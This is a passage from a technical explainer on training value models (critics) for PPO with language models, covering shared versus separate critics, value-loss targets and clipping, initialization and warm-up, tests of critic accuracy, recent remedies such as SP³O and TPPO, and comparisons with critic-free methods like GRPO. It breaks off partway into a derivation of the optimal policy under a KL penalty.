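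These models use causal attention, so the hidden state at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out, one pass over a finished reply therefore gives a value for every position. Each value is the same as if the text had stopped there.

The value before an action has to come from the token just before that action, the same position whose logits gave the action its probability. If the prompt has three tokens and the reply has three, the values 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 in the earlier example come from positions 3, 4 and 5. At position 6 the reply is complete and no reward remains, so the program sets the value there to zero.

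If the head read one position too late, its input would include the token it is supposed to judge, and a baseline must not depend on that token. In the earlier example with returns of 11 and 10, the head would learn to predict 11 after A and 10 after B, both advantages would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Choi and colleagues measured the harm from a similar leak. Their method predicts the baseline for a reply from the hidden states of a second, independent reply to the same prompt. When they used the reply's own hidden states instead, the trained model averaged 40.7 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1 for the full method and 25.8 before training.

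### Shared layers or a separate critic

In OpenAI's 2019 code, the value head sits on the policy itself. The same layers feed both outputs, and the optimizer minimizes a combined loss:

L = L_policy + c · L_value

L_policy is the clipped objective with its sign reversed, L_value is the squared error of the predictions, and the coefficient c weights the value error. The gradient of the value error with respect to the hidden state is (V − G) · w, where G is the target, and it backpropagates through every shared layer. The value loss therefore changes the weights that determine token probabilities, although it contains no information about which tokens to prefer. This can help if both outputs need the same features, but it can also damage the policy, especially early in training, when the predictions are poor. If c is 0.1 and the value gradient is ten times as large as the policy gradient, the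 two losses contribute gradients of equal size to the shared layers.

Hugging Face found that the 2019 code sets the value head's weights, w, to exactly zero, so all predictions start at zero. The gradient that reaches the hidden state from the value loss is proportional to w, so in the first step the value loss changes only the head. Its effect on the shared layers builds up as w grows.

A separate critic has its own copy of the layers, so gradients from the value loss can't update the policy's weights, and the developer can give each network its own learning rate. But Choi and colleagues estimate that a critic as large as the policy roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimization. PPO with a reward model then needs four networks: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. In *Efficient RLHF* (2023), Santacroce, Lu and colleagues measured what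 this requires for Llama 7B (7 billion parameters) on GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

| Method | Full copies of the model | Samples at once | Memory for models | Total memory | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all weights trained | 4 | 1 | 111.8 GB | 220 GB | Not measured |
| PPO with LoRA | 4 | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
| Hydra-PPO, two adapters | 1 | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |
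| Hydra-PPO, one joint adapter | 1 | 4 | 14.3 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 |

The researchers estimated the memory figures in the first row by scaling up from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, because full training of the larger model didn't fit on their machine.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 128, the rank used here, has about 1 million. Training only the corrections saves most of the memory for gradients and optimizer statistics. It also lets several models share one set of frozen weights. If the policy is the original model plus corrections, switching them off gives back the reference model. Likewise, switching off the corrections in a critic that started as the reward model gives back the reward model. Sharing weights within these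 two pairs saved about 20% of the memory.

For Hydra-PPO, Santacroce and colleagues first trained one base model with two heads, one for the next token and one for the reward. They then added one adapter for the policy and another for the critic, so that the policy, critic, reference model and reward model all ran on a single copy of the base model. They used the saved memory for larger batches, which cut the time per sample by 65%.

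In the version with one joint adapter, the policy and the critic share their trainable weights. GPT-4 compared the outputs of all the methods on four datasets. The Llama model had an average expected win rate of 55.5% with separate adapters and 46.5% with a joint adapter, compared with 48.5% before PPO. A smaller model, OPT 1.3B, also did better with separate adapters (52.3% against 47.5%), though both versions improved on the model before PPO. The joint version was highly unstable, and the researchers needed several attempts to find workable settings. They suspect that combining the two roles amplified PPO's existing instability. An adapter has far fewer trainable weights than a full model, so the result may overstate the conflict between policy and critic when all the weights are trainable.

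A critic doesn't have to match the policy in size. OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each with a separate critic of 6 billion, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI also tried reward models of 175 billion parameters, but these were less stable in training, which made them poor starting points for a critic, and using them would have greatly increased the computation. In preliminary tests, reward models of 6 billion parameters led to equally strong policies.

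The critic adds less training time than its extra memory would suggest, because it doesn't generate text token by token. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained critics for models of up to 397 billion parameters and report that each policy step took 27 to 40% longer than with a variant of GRPO.

Choi and colleagues avoid both the second model and the conflict over shared weights by fitting a linear map to the policy's hidden states without sending gradients back into the policy. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this reached the average of 50.1 given above, compared with 49.3 for PPO with a full-size critic. Their map predicts one value per prompt, so every token in a reply gets the same advantage.

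### The value loss and its target

The critic learns by regression. After each batch, the program compares its prediction at every position with a target G_t and minimizes half the squared difference:

L_value = ½ · average of (V(s_t) − G_t)²

If a policy solves a problem 70% of the time for a reward of 1, the targets are a mix of ones and zeros, and predicting 0.7 gives the lowest average loss. That loss is still 0.105, because no prediction made before the outcome can match both results. A perfect critic therefore doesn't have zero loss, and a change in the loss may only mean that the prompts have become more or less predictable.

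The reward model stays fixed throughout the run so that the goal doesn't change, but the critic has to keep learning because the values it predicts change whenever the policy does. When the policy's success rate on a problem rises from 30% to 70%, the correct prediction for its prompt rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

The critic's target can be the actual return or a blend of that return and the critic's later predictions. The usual blend is the critic's old prediction plus the estimated advantage. For the three-token reply, this gives targets of 0.966, 0.98 and 1 at λ = 0.95, whereas at λ = 1 all three equal the final reward of 1. The difference is small in a short reply but large in a long one, where almost none of the final reward would reach the early targets at λ = 0.95. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, therefore used λ = 1 for the critic's targets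 and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. They argue that the critic's regression is less sensitive to noise than the policy gradient is.

Their results with a 32-billion-parameter model fit that argument. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 34.3% when the policy's λ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. *Start Classifying*, by contrast, found λ = 1 best for the policy as well. The two projects used different models, so the best setting probably depends on how noisy the returns are and how good the critic is.

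Many implementations also clip the value loss. They limit the new prediction to a band around the old one and keep the larger of two errors:

L_value = ½ · average of max( (V − G)², (V_clip − G)² )

Here V_clip is V restricted to the range from V_old − ε to V_old + ε. Suppose the old prediction was 0.4, the target is 1 and ε is 0.2. If the first gradient steps raise the prediction to 0.7, V_clip is 0.6. The squared error is 0.09 for V and 0.16 for V_clip. The loss uses the larger error, which doesn't depend on V, so the gradient is zero and the prediction stops moving. If the prediction had fallen to 0.1, the unclipped error would be larger and would push the prediction back up. Like the policy's clip, this one removes the gradient only for further movement in the intended direction.

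The band has the same units as the reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. When rewards are −1 and 1, a band of 0.2 is a tenth of the range. A reward model can give much larger scores. In a later Hugging Face reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, a sample summary scored 4.5. A prediction that starts at −1 and moves by 0.2 per batch would need about 28 batches to reach 4.5.

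The 2019 code's rescaling of the rewards keeps this under control, and the head predicts returns in the rescaled units. The code leaves the rewards' mean unchanged. Subtracting a mean from every token's reward would change the return by an amount proportional to the number of tokens left, which would favour long or short replies wherever length can vary. The later normalization of the advantages affects only the policy's update. It is uncertain how much care this needs in practice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used reward models with very different output ranges and found its PPO experiments quite robust to the difference.

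### Which model the critic starts from

A reward model seems a natural starting point for the critic because it has usually learned from the same kind of text and its last layer already outputs one number. InstructGPT's critic began as a copy of its reward model. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Chinese and English language models, describes the same initialization but with a new final layer.

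A reward model learns to score a complete reply at its last token, and its training does not determine its outputs at earlier positions. A critic, by contrast, has to predict from an unfinished reply the reward that the finished one will receive. Half a proof may deserve a low score as it stands but still have a high value, because the policy is likely to complete it correctly. Yuan and colleagues found that a critic copied from a reward model assigned lower values to earlier positions. Hugging Face saw a similar pattern, with negative values at most tokens except the one that ends the text.

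This bias distorts the advantages. Suppose the expected return is 0.5 at every position of a three-token reply and the actual return is also 0.5, so the true advantages are all zero. If the copied critic predicts −1, −0.5 and 0 before the three tokens, each one-step error is +0.5. At λ = 0.95 the advantages are 1.43, 0.98 and 0.5, because the predictions rise as the text gets closer to completion. If the program then subtracts their average, they become 0.46, 0.01 and −0.47, and PPO discourages the last token even though its true advantage is zero.

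In Yuan and colleagues' runs, early tokens received inflated advantages and replies became much shorter. Accuracy fell soon after training began, and ordinary PPO ended at 5.6% on the AIME problems. The reward is unlikely to have favoured short replies, because it came from a program that checked only the final answer.

Yet reward models worked well as starting points for the critic in earlier projects. In the InternLM2 comparison, a critic copied from the reward model had larger errors for the first few iterations than one copied from the SFT model, but after about 20 iterations its errors were consistently smaller and the policy earned higher rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that the two initializations converged to similar results and differed mainly in early stability. These projects trained on human preferences, so what the reward model had learned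 was directly relevant to the returns the critic had to predict. In long solutions to mathematics problems, a biased critic can make errors at many more positions, and the policy may stop reasoning at length before training corrects the critic.

When a program judges the outputs, there may be no reward model to copy. The value model can instead start from the base model, the SFT model or the current policy, with a new head added. The SFT model and the policy are usually identical at the start of reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues' results favour the current policy, because its hidden states already contain much of the information needed to predict its success. There is less evidence about the base model, but InstructGPT's developers found that their reward model was much the same whether they built it from the base model or the SFT model.

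### Training the critic before the policy

A new value head can't yet predict returns, and a critic copied from a reward model starts out predicting the wrong quantity. Many projects therefore begin with a warm-up that trains only the critic, using replies generated by the frozen policy. The InternLM2 developers ran this warm-up for 50 iterations. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends it as a general replacement for the usual gradual increase in the learning rate.

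Yuan and colleagues found that the value loss fell in two stages during warm-up. It dropped quickly at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly, which they interpret as the critic learning which tokens improve the chances of success. The second stage seems to matter, since accuracy on AIME after 100 steps of PPO was 20.6% with 50 warm-up steps and 30.1% with 100. With 150 it was 25.1%, a drop they attribute to overfitting. With the warm-up and the separate λ for the critic, the collapse in length disappeared and PPO eventually reached 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO under the same length limit.

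The replies used for warm-up also affect the critic. At the start of Shen and colleagues' runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, only 5.0% of replies longer than 24,000 tokens were correct. By step 1,600, 61.8% were. A critic trained only on the initial policy's replies gets few examples of long, correct ones and may learn to predict failure from length alone. The researchers therefore added replies from stronger policies to the warm-up data. The critic's predictions were better early in the main training, and the final average on seven benchmarks was 80.8, compared with 79.9 when the warm-up used only the initial policy's replies. The mixed dataset also had almost ten times as many tokens, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Replies from stronger policies also make the critic overestimate the initial policy, and later training on fresh replies has to correct this.

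A new value head can account for most of the gradient in these early updates. In the same 35-billion-parameter model, the head had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared length of the gradient in the first ten steps. The head's gradient is the error times the hidden state, whereas the gradient passed to the layers below is the error times the head's small weights. Optimizers often shrink the whole gradient when its length passes a threshold, so a large gradient in the head also shrinks the updates to the rest of the model.

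Shen and colleagues tried two remedies. Drawing the head's initial weights with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 instead of 0.01 reduced the average loss over the first 20 steps from 0.72 to 0.45. Predicting zero everywhere would give a loss of 0.5 with their rewards of −1 and 1. By the end of the warm-up the gap had narrowed, with losses of 0.21 and 0.24. Separately, raising the threshold for shrinking updates from 1 to 10 cut the share of updates that were shrunk from 99.7% to 12.5% but left the final loss at 0.20.

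After the warm-up, the critic has to adjust as the policy changes, so developers often make it learn faster than the policy. InternLM2's developers set the critic's learning rate to five times the policy's. Shen and colleagues did the same and also trained the critic for two passes over each batch instead of one.

### How common implementations differ

The 2019 code uses a value head that shares the policy's network, and it clips the value loss. Later software has mostly moved to a separate critic. InstructGPT's critic had a fixed learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the two smaller policies and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest.

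TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, now keeps PPO among its experimental features. According to its documentation page, *PPO Trainer*, the user supplies the value model as a separate network and so chooses its starting weights. The recipe behind the trainer starts the value model as a copy of the reward model. The trainer logs the value loss and the share of value updates affected by clipping. OpenRLHF, another open-source library, also had a separate value model, called the critic, in its 2025 versions. By default, the critic started as a copy of the reward model, and users could choose to freeze the policy for the first steps.

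### Other uses for a trained critic

A critic can judge a prompt before the policy writes a reply, so it can help choose which prompts to train on. Shen and colleagues convert the critic's prediction into an estimated success rate p, combine this with the prompt's past results, and accept the prompt with a probability that peaks at p = 0.5. With their usual minimum acceptance probability of 0.3, a prompt with p = 0.9 has a 55% chance of being accepted. The policy learns little from problems it always solves or always fails, so accepting fewer of them saves generation time. The best benchmark average rose from 79.0 to 80.5 with eight replies per prompt and from 74.4 to 76.9 with one.

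Once training ends, developers normally discard the critic, because the policy can generate text without it. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it to guide a tree search. Before choosing each token, their program explores possible continuations, favoring those with high probability under the policy, high predicted value or few previous visits. The critic scores each new piece of unfinished text, and the program passes the score back up the tree. The program is then most likely to choose the tokens it has visited most often.

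On prompts with a negative tone, the share of continuations with a positive tone rose from 52% with ordinary sampling to 87% with the search. Sampling 50 complete continuations and using the critic to choose one gave only 51%, so the benefit came from using the values while the text was still unfinished. Gains elsewhere were smaller. For a chatbot, the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, but it fell to 1.70 when the researchers replaced the critic with the reward model. With 50 simulations per token and a critic as large as the policy, the search makes generation take up to 100 times as long, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this.

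## Tests of whether the value head learns correct values

To test whether a critic's predictions are correct, researchers have the policy finish the same partial reply many times, estimate the true value from the outcomes, and compare the critic's prediction with that estimate. The value loss can't show whether the predictions are correct because it compares each one with the outcome of a single reply, and one success or failure is weak evidence of the chance of success.

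### Stopping a reply and sampling the rest

To test a critic, researchers stop a reply partway, sample many independent continuations from the same policy, score them and average the scores. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the expected score from that point. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it estimates the probability of success. With γ at 1 and no KL penalty, the critic should predict that probability. If 96 of 128 continuations are correct, the estimated value is 0.75, and a critic that predicts 0.50 is about 0.25 too low.

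The estimate is noisy too. For a true value p and K continuations, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K). At p = 0.5, this is 0.125 for 16 continuations, 0.044 for 128 and 0.031 for 256. With 16 continuations, even a perfect critic could have a measured mean squared error of up to 0.016. On average, the noise adds the same amount to the error of every critic tested on the same states, which makes the relative differences between them look smaller.

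A change in value is harder to measure than the value itself. The difference between two value estimates near 0.5, each from 128 continuations, has a standard error of 0.063. If the true change is 0.02, the estimated change has the wrong sign about 37% of the time, so even a perfect critic would disagree with it that often. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports its results twice, once for all nonzero changes and once for changes larger than one standard error.

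The choice of stopping points can also hide changes. Wang and colleagues stopped each reply at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. In a 4,000-token reply, these stops are 400 tokens apart, so a mistake that the model corrects within 400 tokens may go undetected.

The length limit on continuations can also affect the estimates. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) allowed each continuation 8,192 new tokens but limited each full reply in training to 8,192. A reply stopped at token 7,000 would have had only 1,192 tokens left in training, so for long replies the estimates may be higher than the values the critic was trained to predict.

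### Early diagnoses

Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024) made the test part of training. Their method, VinePPO, has no learned critic and instead estimates the value at each reasoning step by sampling extra continuations. The estimates are unbiased but take a lot of compute. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) calculated that sampling four continuations of 1,024 tokens at every 120 tokens of a 2,048-token reply adds about 70,000 tokens per reply. An iteration then takes 4.3 times as much compute as one of ordinary PPO. With four continuations, the standard error at a value of 0.5 is 0.25.

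In 2025, Yuan and colleagues kept the learned critic and tried to fix it with VC-PPO, which combines the warm-up and the separate λ described in the previous section. The warm-up gives the critic a better starting point, and the λ gives it a better target, but Shan and colleagues used both and still found the critic's predictions poor.

One of their tests measured how often a critic could pick the best of several ways to continue a solution. For each of 1,024 problems, they sampled eight candidate segments, estimated the value after each from 32 continuations, and checked whether the critic gave its highest score to the candidate with the highest estimate. An ordinary critic picked the best of two candidates 60% of the time, the best of four 39% and the best of eight 20%, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% for random guessing. Noise in the estimates also lowers these scores, because it can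 easily reverse the order of two candidates with nearly equal values. But a second kind of critic scored 71%, 49% and 33% on the same candidates, so noise can't explain all of the ordinary critic's errors.

### Larger critics and critics that reason in words

Shan and colleagues first tested whether a bigger critic would predict more accurately. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size and repeated each setup with ten random seeds. The test set had 14,190 partial solutions, with 16 continuations each. The average error was about the same at every size, but within each size the error varied sharply from seed to seed.

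The better critic in the ranking test was a generative critic, which reads the problem and the partial solution, writes a short analysis and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate. The program divides the critic's number by 10 to get a prediction v, and training gives the critic a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the outcome of the reply. At every model size, this critic had a lower error than the ordinary one, and its error fell as the model grew.

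A strong general model can't simply replace the trained critic. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129 with information about the policy in its prompt and 0.164 without it, compared with 0.051 for the trained generative critic. Predicting a solution's value requires estimating how often this particular policy recovers from its mistakes, as well as judging the solution itself.

Shan and colleagues explain the ordinary critic's plateau using circuit complexity, the theory of how much a circuit of a given size and depth can compute. A transformer that outputs its prediction in one pass has a fixed number of layers, regardless of text length. If its numerical precision grows only slowly with input length, it can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth can solve. The larger class P contains every problem solvable in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, including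 some that seem to need many steps in sequence. Earlier theoretical work constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no such transformer can compute those values in one pass, even with more parameters, because it needs the additional steps that writing out intermediate reasoning provides.

The argument assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Its hard problems are special constructions, and it isn't known whether the values of partial mathematics solutions are hard to compute in the same way. The theorem concerns exact values under the best possible policy as inputs grow indefinitely, while a PPO critic needs only a good approximation for the current policy on texts of bounded length. A critic may also need very long reasoning to overcome the limit, and the generative critic wrote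 only about 300 tokens on average.

In this experiment, the final error differed greatly between seeds, which suggests that training often failed to find the best critic the network could represent. If the architecture set the limit, runs with different seeds should have ended near the same error. Several later studies improved one-pass critics by changing only the training, which supports this explanation.

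### Predictions that stay flat within a reply

Li and colleagues studied the errors of an ordinary critic. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 0 or 1, no KL penalty, and γ and λ both set to 1. They then stopped 64 replies at 19 points each and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from every point to estimate the value there. The estimates often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next while the critic's predictions barely moved, a pattern they call value flattening. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful replies from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each reply.

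Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in an 8-billion-parameter model. In one reply, the policy followed a correct step with the false claim that an equation had only one solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across 512 replies per checkpoint, the critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. The last figure excludes about half of the intervals because the estimate didn't change in them. This mostly happens when every continuation succeeds, or every one fails, at both ends of the interval.

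A flat critic, whose predictions barely change within a reply, can still reduce variance because its predictions differ between easy and hard prompts. With λ at 1, the advantage is the reward minus the prediction, R − V(s_t), so every token in a reply gets nearly the same advantage, as in GRPO. The expected gradient stays correct, but PPO loses the ability to credit a good step in a failed reply, which is the main reason to have a value for every token.

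Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. When λ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, every position in a reply has the same target, R. Let v_t be the prediction at position t and v̄ the average over the reply's T positions. Each error is then

v_t − R = (v_t − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this and averaging over the reply gives a cross term, 2(v̄ − R) times the average of v_t − v̄. That average is zero, so

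average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

The loss is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions within the reply. For the earlier reply with predictions of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 and a reward of 1, the two terms are 0.188 and 0.016. A critic that predicted 0.567 at all three positions would have the same mean and a lower loss.

On any single reply, then, variation in the predictions adds to the loss. The true values still give the lowest loss on average over many replies. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of success at the start. Halfway through it takes a step that is equally likely to be good or bad, and its chance of success becomes 0.9 or 0.1. We can compare a critic that predicts the true values before and after the step with one that always predicts 0.5:

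| Critic | Squared error of the mean | Variance within the reply | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The accurate critic incurs a penalty of 0.04 on every reply, but its second prediction contains information about the outcome, which lowers the other term by 0.12. If the step is good and the reply succeeds, a constant prediction of 0.7 would do even better on that reply. No critic can make that prediction at the start, though, because the step hasn't happened yet.

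The identity therefore doesn't prove that a critic's predictions must become flat. A critic that can distinguish good steps from bad ones can lower its loss by varying its predictions, but until it can do so, variation only increases the loss, and training can easily settle on flat predictions.

Li and colleagues propose redundancy as a second cause. Neighbouring states differ by one token, so their hidden states, and hence their gradients, are nearly the same. A reply of 4,000 tokens produces 4,000 error terms but far fewer distinct training signals, and the sum of these terms pushes nearby predictions in the same direction. They measured gradient similarity and found that it fell as the distance between positions increased.

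They also trained critics on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes, where they could compare the critics' predictions with the true values. The predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. But they used the same training settings for every grid size, so larger grids also got less training per square.

### Training the critic at three positions

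Their remedy, SP³O, leaves the policy update unchanged and applies the value loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of each reply, plus a fourth position at 95% in replies of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token. Its error was 36% lower than an ordinary critic's at the 30% position, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. The error is measured after subtracting each reply's average, so it reflects how the predictions vary within a reply and ignores their overall level. The critic was trained at these same positions, so the figures may overstate the improvement elsewhere.

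The policy improved along with the critic. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% with SP³O and 37.6% with ordinary PPO, while an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5% and 48.5%. On the smaller model, training at three, four or eight positions gave higher rewards than training at 16 or 64, which came close to ordinary PPO. Without the extra position near the end, 18.3% of outputs were repetitive, compared with 1.1% with it.

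Choosing three positions at random for each reply gave a score of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. The variance penalty covers three predictions whether the positions are random or fixed, so applying it to fewer positions can't fully explain the gain from fixed positions. Random positions are a sample from the full loss and on average push the critic in much the same direction as that loss, while fixed positions always keep the training signals well apart. This difference fits the redundancy explanation better, although random positions would usually be some distance apart too.

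### Classification, running totals and the policy's own hidden states

Three other remedies from 2026 change the critic's input or the form of its output. *Start Classifying* replaces the critic's single predicted value with a probability distribution over 101 values. The target for each reply is a narrow bell curve around its return, and the critic learns by cross-entropy, the loss used for next-token prediction in pretraining. PPO uses the average of the predicted distribution as the value, so the policy update doesn't change.

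On partial solutions to AIME problems, with 256 continuations sampled at each of four points, classification reduced the mean squared error by 19%. The improvement was largest where the policy was likely to fail, with an error of 0.296 for the ordinary critic and 0.121 for the new one. The ordinary critic was overconfident in these states, so PPO penalized failures too heavily. Its average advantage was −0.60 for failed replies and +0.23 for successful ones, while the new critic's averages were about −0.46 and +0.46. The comparison with sampled continuations is stronger evidence of accuracy than the equal size of the new critic's averages, since a perfect critic produces equal sizes only if half of the replies succeed.

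With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on five sets of competition problems rose from 15.9% to 18.7%. A critic with two classes, success and failure, scored 15.5%, and one with the same 101 values but unsmoothed targets scored 14.9%, so neither a larger output layer nor a classification loss was enough to produce this gain.

Wang and colleagues instead built the change in value into the critic. When the outcome is success or failure, each new token is a piece of evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of success, log[V/(1 − V)], change by

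log [ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ]

where the two probabilities are those of the token among continuations that succeed and among those that fail. Suppose the value is 0.5 and the next token is three times as common in successes. The odds go from 1 to 3 and the value rises to 0.75. A second such token brings the odds to 9 and the value to 0.9. The critic in TPPO outputs one such change at each position, adds up all the changes so far and converts the total into a probability. It trains on the same final outcomes as before. Each change affects every later prediction, so its gradient combines the errors at all later positions, and neighbouring positions no longer have identical training signals. Nothing guarantees that the changes it learns are the true ones.

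With the policy frozen, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. When the policy was trained too, the advantage over ordinary PPO grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 percentage points at the last four checkpoints. These gains are small for a critic meant to track each step, although noise in the estimates also lowers the scores.

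Wang and colleagues also report that the signs of the advantages were correct 15 to 20 percentage points more often with the new critic. This is only weak evidence that its value predictions are more accurate, because they always lie strictly between 0 and 1. When the reward is 0 or 1, any prediction in that range gives a positive advantage after success and a negative one after failure. An ordinary critic can predict values outside the range, which can give the wrong sign.

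The trained policies improved much more than expected from the improvement in tracking. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 41.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model. The choice of loss also mattered, because a version with the running total but the usual squared error deteriorated early in training.

Choi and colleagues predict values with a linear map from the policy's own hidden states. They compared its predictions for whole prompts with those of separate critics, using the average score of eight replies as the reference. The tests covered five datasets and four models of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters. The linear map had the smaller average error in 16 of the 20 combinations and the higher correlation in 18. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the linear map's correlation was 0.87 on mathematics and 0.61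 on programming, compared with 0.68 and 0.06 for the separate critic.

In this comparison, the separate critic saw only the prompt, while the linear map also used hidden states and uncertainty from a finished reply. Both learned from 4,096 examples, which is very few for training a full network. The results show that a policy's hidden states contain much of the information needed to predict its success on a prompt, but not whether the same states can be used to predict how its chances of success change within a reply.

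### Whether to drop the critic

The problems with critics make methods without one, such as GRPO, attractive. If the critic's predictions barely change from token to token and λ is 1, removing the critic loses little information about which tokens deserve credit.

However, GRPO needs several replies to every prompt. Choi and colleagues show why this matters when the total number of replies is fixed. With B replies in a batch and m replies per prompt, the variance of the gradient is

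Σ_w / B + (m / B) Σ_b

where Σ_w measures how much gradients differ between replies to the same prompt and Σ_b how much the average gradient differs between prompts. With equally good baselines, one reply to each of 512 prompts therefore gives a less noisy gradient than eight replies to each of 64. An approximate measurement on a 7-billion-parameter model agreed, and the difference was larger when the prompts covered several subjects. A critic makes it possible to use one reply per prompt, because the baseline doesn't depend on other replies.

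In direct comparisons, PPO with an ordinary critic and methods without one perform about equally well. The table gives average scores in percent. The critic-free method is GRPO in the first five rows and its variant DAPO in the rest.

| Study | Model size | Tasks | PPO, ordinary critic | No critic | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4B | Mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
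| Li and colleagues | 8B | Mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4B | Mathematics | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8B | Mathematics | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Shan and colleagues | 8B | Mathematics | 50.9 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| *Start Classifying* | 7B | Competition mathematics | 15.9 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| *Start Classifying* | 7B | Questions with a search tool | 44.9 | 43.6 | 47.1 |
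| Choi and colleagues | 4B | Six subjects and general tests | 57.2 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| Choi and colleagues | 7B | Six subjects and general tests | 49.3 | 48.0 | 49.9 |

Ordinary PPO is ahead in five rows and behind in four, never by more than 1.7 points. Most of these numbers come from a single training run. Shan and colleagues ran GRPO and VC-PPO, their version of PPO, three times each, and found a spread of 0.7 to 0.8 points between runs of the same method, which the averages in the table don't show. Most of the differences between ordinary PPO and the critic-free methods are hardly larger than that spread. The clearest win for a critic is Yuan and colleagues' lead of about six points over GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model, but that is one comparison on one set of problems.

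The last column is higher in every row, but each number in it comes from the team that invented the method and had the most reason to tune it. The training setup can also matter more than the critic. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model and tested it on nearly the same seven benchmarks. The base model scored 23.6% in one project and 23.1% in the other, but ordinary PPO raised the score to 48.5% in one and only 37.5% in the other. The team that got 37.5% reached at most 45.9% with TPPO, which is still below the other team's result for ordinary PPO. The two projects used different training problems, among other differences.

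Shan and colleagues trained every method for 200 steps, but the methods used different amounts of computation. By their count, VC-PPO used 2.1 times as much as GRPO, including the critic's pretraining, and scored 0.9 points more. The generative critic used 4.5 times as much as GRPO and scored 1.9 points more. GRPO could have trained for much longer with the same amount of computation as either of these, although the researchers report that the other methods were levelling off while their own was still improving. For an ordinary critic, which generates no text, the difference in running time is probably smaller than the difference in computation.

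Choi and colleagues matched compute budgets most fairly. They gave their method and DAPO the same time on the same processors, training the smaller model for two days on four GPUs and the larger for six days. Their method beat DAPO by 1.4 and 2.0 points. It also beat, by 1.7 and 1.6 points, a third method that used two replies per prompt and took each reply's reward as the baseline for the other. The third method differed from theirs only in the baseline, so predicting the value worked better than using a single observed reward. Their PPO runs used the same number of replies per update but also had to train a full-size critic.

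Almost all of this evidence comes from models of at most 9 billion parameters and from tasks whose answers a program can check. Sampling a group of replies takes more compute when each rollout is a long episode with many tool calls, so there is a stronger case for using a critic when training agents. In that setting, the critic can predict one value per turn instead of one per token.

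## What theory says about how far training moves the model

PPO and similar methods without a critic follow the gradient of much the same objective, so results about the policy that objective leads to apply to both. These results are clearest when the reward includes the KL penalty, because the optimal policy then has a simple formula.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

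J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

where r is the reward, ρ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy can be any distribution over replies, and define

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all replies. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/ρ(y)] + β log Z. When we substitute this into J, the terms in ρ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

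The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is π*, which is the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

Take a prompt with three possible replies, of which only the third is correct:

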